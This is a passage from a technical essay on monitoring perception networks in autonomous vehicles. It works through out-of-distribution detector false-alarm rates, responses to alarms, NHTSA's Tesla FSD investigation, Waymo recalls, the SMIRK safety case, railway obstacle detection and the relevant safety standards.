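A catch rate of 80% is realistic for a good detector on some image sets and too high for others. The large network EVA02-L caught 83% of the OOD images in NINCO with its best detector. But on the 655 unfamiliar photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues found inside ImageNet, no combination of network and detector they tried caught more than 49%. At that rate, there would be 1.8 real alarms an hour, or 0.1% of all alarms. None of these images are street scenes, so the rate for a car could be higher or lower.

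The false alarm rate per frame also depends on whether the OOD detector scores whole frames or individual boxes. If it scores boxes and accepts 95% of ordinary ones, a frame with ten ordinary boxes has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the boxes are independent. At 10 frames per second, that is about 14,400 frames with a false alarm every hour. Lowering the object detector's confidence threshold gives more unknown objects a box, but it also increases false alarms because there are more boxes to score.

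### A stricter threshold

The obvious response is to accept more ordinary frames. How many more OOD frames the detector then misses depends on how the two groups of scores overlap. The table is based on the assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the detector catches 80% of OOD frames when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Its AUROC is then 96%, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks.

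| Ordinary frames accepted | False alarms per hour | OOD frames caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,800 | 80% | 0.16% |
| 99% | 360 | 56% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 36 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 11% | 10% |

Even with the strictest threshold, the detector raises nine false alarms for every correct one and misses almost nine out of ten OOD frames. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so a developer has to measure these rates on recorded drives. As with error rates in slices, showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 independent frames without a false alarm.

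Other kinds of monitor have a similar setting. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes one that records which neurons are on and off for each training input. In operation, it raises a warning if the current pattern isn't among the recorded ones. Developers can reduce the number of warnings by allowing a pattern to differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. For a layer with 40 neurons, one recorded pattern covers only itself with no tolerance, 41 patterns if one neuron may differ, and 821 if two may. Audi used a version of the toolkit to assess the quality of a component for automated motorway driving, but this does not establish that the monitor ran in Audi's cars.

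### Combining frames over time

An unfamiliar object usually stays in view for more than one frame. A scooter rider visible for four seconds appears in 40 frames, so an average of 3.6 OOD frames an hour could mean one such rider every 11 hours. The detector only has to flag the rider in one of those 40 frames, as long as it does so early enough for the car to respond.

Suppose the car reacts only when the detector flags five frames in a row. If frames were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur roughly once in 90 hours, while the rider would trigger the rule more than 99% of the time. But the fifth flagged frame would come 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 60 km/h travels almost seven metres in that time.

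This calculation is far too optimistic because frames are not independent. If all the false alarms came from reflections on wet asphalt that last one second each, the 1,800 flagged frames would come from 180 reflections, and every reflection would trigger the rule. The real rate could be anywhere from one false alarm in 90 hours to 180 an hour. Misses can also repeat across frames. A rider whose outline resembles a pedestrian's may look familiar to the detector in all 40 frames. The useful figures for a developer are therefore false alarms per hour of driving and the share of unfamiliar *objects* flagged in time, both measured after applying the rule for combining frames.

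### Ignoring what is not in the way

Most unfamiliar things, such as an odd sculpture in a front garden, are harmless. If one false alarm in 20 concerns something in the car's path, ignoring the others reduces false alarms from 1,800 an hour to 90. The detector must then score each pixel or box, because an alarm about a whole frame doesn't show where in the frame the unfamiliar thing is.

The path is difficult to define. A child in an unusual costume on the pavement could step into it within a second, so the filter has to include anything that could enter the path while the car is stopping. It also has to estimate where the unfamiliar object is and how it might move, which is harder when the system can't identify it. Fog and a dirty lens affect the whole image, so alarms about them must bypass the filter.

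### What the car does after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues treat responding to monitor alerts as part of deploying a network. They say developers have to define the immediate action, assess how much the alert matters, and decide how to fix the underlying problem. For a car, the immediate action is usually to slow down, hand control to a driver, or stop.

Of the possible responses to an alarm, slowing down requires the least certainty. A car braking hard on a dry road (8 m/s²) stops in about 17 metres from 60 km/h and about 8 metres from 40 km/h, not counting any delay before the brakes act. A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds, but slowing down is unusable as a response if false alarms occur every two seconds.

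Handing over takes much longer, because a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the situation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time. If fog limits the view to 50 metres, the car reaches a person three seconds after they come into view. Handover therefore suits conditions that worsen gradually, such as increasing rain, better than an object that suddenly appears. Until the driver takes over, the car has to keep driving with the perception network whose input the detector has just flagged as unfamiliar.

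A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so it has to stop or ask remote staff for help while it waits somewhere safe. If it stops in a traffic lane, it could be hit from behind. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find a free space, which may be impossible if the alarm was caused by a blinded camera and the car has no other sensor.

An alarm can help prevent a crash only if the driver or the car responds in time. A driver can't react to a warning light that comes on half a second before impact, but automatic hard braking in that half-second would at least lower the speed from 60 to about 46 km/h. The threshold also depends on the response. A developer can use a loose threshold to make the car slow down slightly and keep more distance, and a much stricter one to make it stop.

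### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) covers both how the system detects poor visibility and how it then warns the driver. Tesla built what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. On 28 June 2024, the day after reporting a fatal crash from November 2023, Tesla began developing an update to the system. NHTSA is now also concerned about the updated version.

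The investigation started in October 2024 with four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. It now covers nine crashes and, by NHTSA's estimate, 3.2 million cars, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents. NHTSA thinks there may be more crashes because Tesla said that limits in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant ones. A miss rate can't be calculated from these crashes alone, because that requires knowing how often the cameras were degraded, including when the system noticed or nothing happened.

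In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for nearly everything needed to judge such a detector. It requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the threshold, and the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, its recognition, the alert to the driver and the system switching off. Separately, NHTSA asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking and whether they led to more missed detections.

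In the letter, NHTSA notes that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks why. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false but easier to miss when it is real, so this change could matter as much as a change of threshold. Drivers may also have had the wrong expectations. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain public statements including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

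It is unclear how closely Tesla's system resembles an OOD detector. NHTSA's questions about training examples and classification thresholds suggest a network trained to recognise particular kinds of poor visibility. Such a network can detect glare very well if its training data included many examples, but there is no reason to expect it to react to something new. But NHTSA describes the conditions in the crashes, such as fog, glare and dust, as common, so a developer could have listed them as slices and measured the misses in each.

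Tesla's answers were due by 12 August. As of early December, NHTSA had apparently neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation. The investigation has reached the engineering analysis stage, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### Robotaxi recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recalled its driving software several times since late 2025. The recall that most clearly involves an unusual scene concerns flooding and covers 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). NHTSA (2026) summarises the defect as software that may let the car "slow and then drive into standing water".

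The car's slowing may mean that some part of the system detected the water but the car responded wrongly. The car may also have slowed for another reason, without detecting the water at all.

Two further recalls concern closed motorway lanes. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that, according to NHTSA (2026), might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports more than a dozen incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

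The problem returned in the autumn, with at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo then updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and days later the company issued the new recall (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). It covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A second recall on the same day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

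Closed lanes may have been unfamiliar to the software before the June recall, but afterward they were a known weakness. By October, the appropriate tool was a test slice with many examples of closed lanes, covering different arrangements of cones, signs and barriers, by day and at night. The ban has the same effect as removing freeways from the operational design domain (ODD), which is a safe response until the developers can show a low error rate in that slice.

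Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 probably had little to do with unfamiliar inputs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off. The cars had evidently reacted to the bus, so the mistake was driving on too soon.

The cars' behaviour at the flood and the closed lanes doesn't show whether an OOD detector was running. A car would have driven on if it had no detector, if its detector gave the scene a high familiarity score, or if its planning software didn't act on the alarm. Each case needs a different repair, and telling them apart would require the car's logs of scores, alarms and planned actions.

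## Building a safety argument from coverage and detection results

A safety case for the pedestrian detector can use each method to address a different part of the risk. Slice tests bound how often the network errs in the conditions that developers listed and tested. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should limit how often the car acts on wrong answers in all other conditions. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes an argument of this kind. Developers first fill the gaps that *k*-projection coverage and other measures reveal in the test set, then add a run-time monitor for inputs that no test set covers. Inputs that pass the monitor but still make the network fail are the residual risk, and developers add them to the next test set.

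### The undetected error rate

An error is undetected if the network gives a wrong answer and the OOD detector raises no alarm. If π is the share of frames that are OOD, the undetected error rate is

*U* = (1 − π) · *U*ᵢₙ + π · *U*ₒᵤₜ,

where *U*ᵢₙ is the share of in-distribution frames with an undetected error, and *U*ₒᵤₜ is the same share for OOD frames.

Slice tests give an upper limit for *U*ᵢₙ. If the slices don't overlap, the limit is Σ *f*ₛ*e*ₛ, where *f*ₛ is the share of familiar frames that belong to slice *s* and *e*ₛ is the upper bound on the error rate there. The OOD detector may catch some of these errors, but it is safer not to count on that. The shares have to come from operational data, because test sets deliberately over-represent rare conditions. In the earlier example, with misses of 2% in daylight and 30% on rainy nights, the average rises from 3.4% to 6.2% if rainy nights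 make up 15% of the data instead of 5%, even though the miss rate within each slice is the same.

For the OOD term, suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD, the network is wrong on half of OOD frames, and the OOD detector accepts 20% of OOD frames. If the network's errors are independent of the detector's acceptances, the network is wrong on half of the accepted OOD frames, so *U*ₒᵤₜ is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The OOD term is then 0.0001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 frames.

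Without independence, the network could be right on all 20 accepted frames or wrong on all 20. In general, for an error rate *e* and an acceptance rate *a*,

max(0, *e* + *a* − 1) ≤ *U*ₒᵤₜ ≤ min(*e*, *a*).

The OOD term can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2 in 100,000 frames. A correlation of 0.5 between the two events is enough to reach the upper limit. Even at that limit, the OOD detector reduces the term, which would be 5 in 100,000 without it.

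Assuming independence changes this result by at most a factor of two, because the network errs so often on OOD frames. The assumption matters far more when both failure rates are small. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, assuming independence gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

Familiar frames may well contribute much more. If slice tests show only that the error rate is below 1%, up to 1,000 in 100,000 familiar frames could contain an error, about a thousand times the OOD term. Comparing by frame somewhat understates the risk from unfamiliar objects, because tracking software can compensate for a single missed frame, but the network may miss an unfamiliar object in every frame until the car reaches it. Developers should therefore calculate both terms per encounter with a road user, not per frame.

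### Why the two failures tend to coincide

Most OOD detectors use the logits or features of the network they monitor, so their failures are not independent of the network's. When the network confuses a wheelchair user with a cyclist, the wrong answer and the high familiarity score have the same cause. This dependence can also help. If the network tends to be unsure when it is wrong, a score based on confidence catches more errors than it would if the failures were independent. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be stronger on a new kind of object.

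A monitor with its own sensor or its own network shares fewer causes of failure with the perception network, but fog, for example, still affects two cameras at once. Measuring the joint failure rate directly is better than multiplying the two separate rates. Developers can run the network and the OOD detector on the same unfamiliar objects and count how often the network errs and the detector fails to flag the object. If this never happens with 300 independently chosen objects, the joint rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and this holds even if the two do not fail independently. The result applies only to the kinds of object from which the developers drew those 300.

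No such remedy exists for π before release. Its value depends on what the cars will encounter, and test drives show only what earlier cars encountered, on other routes and in other years. Abrecht and colleagues add that events that each almost never happen can together be too common to ignore. π is also hard to estimate from the alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 80%, alarms occur on 5.0075% of frames if π is one in 10,000, and on 5.015% if it is twice that. A developer is unlikely to know the false alarm rate nearly precisely enough to tell these apart. People can check a random sample of frames from cars in service, but only after release, and the sample measures π only for the past.

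### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its safety case, along with the code and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They followed AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence, from requirements to test logs. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

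When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the area around the detection. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. This OOD detector therefore protects against braking for a cone or a box that YOLOv5 has mistaken for a person. It can't help when YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian, and each of its false alarms cancels a correct detection.

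Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images that played no part in its development:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as first stated, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

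The network alone has too many false detections. The OOD detector corrects this, but it also raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row passes only because the limit used in the results is looser than the one in the requirement.

A more serious problem in the slice results is that SMIRK appears to exceed the 7% limit on misses for the slice "male pedestrians". Only three of the simulator's eight human figures appear in these test images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The slice therefore contains only the construction worker. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the OOD detector cancelled, all of them within 50 metres. Each figure goes through the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show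 him within that distance, and SMIRK then misses him in about 9% of them. This does not show in the average over all three figures, and the extra analysis in the safety case covers the child instead.

This probably happened because the three figures in the training data wore casual or office clothes. In that sense the OOD detector worked as designed, because it flagged an appearance that was missing from training. The alarm is dangerous because SMIRK responds to it by not braking. Braking would be much safer when the detector flags a person in unfamiliar clothes.

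Borg and colleagues also ran 25 braking scenarios. Each shows one of six figures walking in one of five directions, and together they cover 21 of the 30 possible pairs, although the researchers describe them as covering every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the only scenario where a person comes straight towards the car, she starts 20 metres away and the car hits her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h).

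The safety case also discloses other gaps. The simulated scenes contain little besides the pedestrian, so the network learns little about telling pedestrians from other objects. All human figures share one radar signature. The OOD detector was so unreliable at close range that SMIRK doesn't use it for objects less than 10 metres away. The network found 84% of people cut off by the edge of the image, and adding the OOD detector reduced this to 78%. The requirements also exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road.

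### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use independence much more boldly in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They consider a driverless freight train with a top speed of 120 km/h, where the hazard is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. They accept at most 10⁻⁷ such events per hour, the limit for the second-highest of four railway safety levels.

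The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras and processors. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. So the train fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. A module then misses 0.04², or 0.16%, and all three together miss 0.0016³, or about four in a billion. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, the hazard rate is

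(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit. (By the same formula, a single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a mistake.)

This result holds only if all six channels fail independently. If a small share *c* of obstacles is invisible to all of them, such as grey rocks at dusk, the hazard rate is at least *c*/12 per hour. It can then stay within the limit only if *c* is below about one in 830,000. Showing that directly would require about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. One train encountering two obstacles a day would need more than 3,000 years to reach that number.

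Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test for independence instead. For each image, they would find the pixels that determined each channel's output, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two patterns are related. Finding no relationship would be weak evidence of independence, because the test can miss a relationship that exists, and because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a rock that has low contrast everywhere. For fog and sandstorms, Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 allows this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, so they turn to UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products.

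The 4% also needs support. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) calculates that random testing would take 367,702 independent images to estimate an error rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence. The paper objects to random testing because images that look varied to a person may all exercise the same parts of the network.

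They therefore divide the possible images into classes by analysing the network's layers. Two images belong to the same class if a path of intermediate images connects them and the network's answer stays the same all along it. The probability of a dangerous error is then approximately

*p* ≈ Σ *p*ᵢ + *p*\*,

where the sum covers every known class of missed obstacles, *p*ᵢ is the probability that an image falls into class *i*, and *p*\* is the probability of a class that nobody has found yet. They cautiously assume that the network misses every obstacle in an unknown class. The formula has the same structure as the undetected error rate, with one term for known failures and one for the rest.

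To estimate *p*, they test the network on batches of random images, each large enough to include every known class. If *m* is the average share of missed obstacles per batch, *s* the standard deviation between batches and *w* the number of batches, the upper confidence limit is

*m* + *t* · *s*/√*w*,

where *t* comes from Student's distribution and depends on the confidence level and *w*.

No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so Peleska and colleagues use invented figures for their example. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. With three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each, there are 330 error classes, each with a probability of about 0.00012. It would take about 53,000 random images, on average, to include every class, so seven batches of that size already need as many images as plain random testing. The average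 *m* is the share of all test images with a missed obstacle, which random testing also gives. The classes help to show that the tests have exercised the whole network, but they don't reduce the number of images needed for the estimate. The term *p*\* covers only classes that occur in the image collection, so a kind of obstacle that nobody photographed affects neither *m* nor *p*\*.

In the same example, each channel would wrongly report an obstacle in 4% of images of an empty track. Since one channel is enough to stop the train, six independent channels would stop it unnecessarily in about 22% of such images. Independence lowers the calculated number of missed obstacles but raises the number of unnecessary stops.

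### Showing safety by driving

Driving on real roads avoids the problem of estimating π, because unfamiliar objects and joint failures occur at their true rates. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse requires 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

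Fleets have grown since then. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in just over 13 months. But those miles would be evidence only about the software that drove them, and Waymo changed its software after several recalls in about a year. Mileage also comes too late to justify the first release. And an average over all miles can hide a weakness on rainy nights, just as an average over images can.

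The calculation also shows how far frame error rates are from accident rates. At 10 frames a second, an undetected error in 1 of 100,000 frames means one about every three hours. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles means one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving. The car would make about 1.3 million undetected errors in that time, and almost all of them would have to be harmless for the car to match human drivers. Slice tests and OOD detection can't show that, so the safety argument also needs tests of the whole car, including its tracking, planning and brakes.

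### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to find as many hazardous scenarios as they can and reduce the risk in them. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires them to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in service to check that estimate and identify new risks. Slice tests apply to the known scenarios. OOD alarms from the fleet can help with monitoring, though they miss any input the detector doesn't flag.

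The standard calls for quantitative acceptance criteria for each hazard but leaves developers to set the values. Sahu and Carlan note that it requires test data to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data.

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and provides long checklists of what the safety case must address. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the standard sets no quantitative requirements for safety levels, so they took their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour from railway research.

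ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the most specific to neural networks in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality of training and test data, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. It doesn't set a general error rate for perception networks either, nor a minimum for pairwise coverage or AUROC.

So all three let the developer set the numerical limits, as EASA's objectives do in aviation. The older car standard ISO 26262 gives target rates for random hardware failures, but for software it prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. A single limit for all perception networks would make little sense, since a missed pedestrian matters less in a car whose lidar can independently trigger braking. But developers who choose their own limits can choose ones they already meet, or loosen them later, so an assessor should ask for the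 limits and the reasons for them before testing begins.

### Whether to accept such evidence

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) lists what must be true for a test result to support a claim about operation. The test set must be able to reveal the faults that matter, and it must represent the operating conditions. The measured figure must be related to performance on the road. The result must also extend to unknown causes of failure, which is the hardest condition to meet.

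They also show how a good test score can hide a weakness. In 383 street images, they covered the lower half of every pedestrian that a network had detected. Ten of the network's internal feature maps had been active for the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases, but after the covering they were active in only 5% to 25%. These feature maps evidently rely on visible legs. The network could still have a low miss rate on a test set with few people behind prams or parked cars, and this reliance would go unnoticed. Burton and colleagues add that test data probably share the biases of the training data.

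This is a strong objection to using the combined formula to produce a single number. An assessor who sees "1 in 100,000" can easily forget that π was a guess and that independence was an assumption. In the train example, such a calculation gives a failure rate of about once in 300,000 years for a system of six mediocre channels, and no realistic test could confirm the independence behind that figure.

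The argument for accepting the evidence before release is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can write the specification that a full proof would need, and there is no fleet mileage yet. Slice bounds are statistical results about stated conditions, and developers can use a failure in one of them to decide which images to collect. Publishing the parts of the argument also lets others check it, as readers can for the construction worker using SMIRK's slice tables.

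Slice bounds are reasonable grounds for operating in the tested conditions if tests of the whole car show that the remaining errors rarely cause harm. Results for the OOD detector deserve less weight. They are grounds for expecting alarms on the kinds of input tested, with the response the car will actually make. A value for the OOD term should count towards approval only if the safety case also holds at the upper dependence bound and at a pessimistic value of π. A developer who can't meet that condition can narrow the ODD, or release the car in stages with a safety driver and use the recordings to check the assumptions.

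| Claim | Evidence needed | Do the two methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| These conditions were tested | Test images with checked labels for each listed combination | Yes, slice coverage does |
| The error rate in each tested slice is below *x* | Enough independent, randomly chosen images per slice, and a correction for testing many slices | Yes, if the slices are large enough |
| No weak slice remains | A complete list of the conditions that affect the network | No, a search can only make weak slices less likely |
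| The OOD detector flags these kinds of unfamiliar input | Its catch rate on them, at the threshold used in the car | Yes, for those kinds only |
| Errors on unfamiliar inputs rarely go undetected | A count of joint failures on a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs | Only for the kinds tested, because no representative sample exists before release |
| The average error rate in familiar conditions is below *x* | Slice bounds, and the frequency of each slice in operation | Partly, because the frequencies must come from operating records |
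| The error rate in operation is below *x* | All of the above, plus the share of OOD inputs in operation | No, this also takes data from cars in service |
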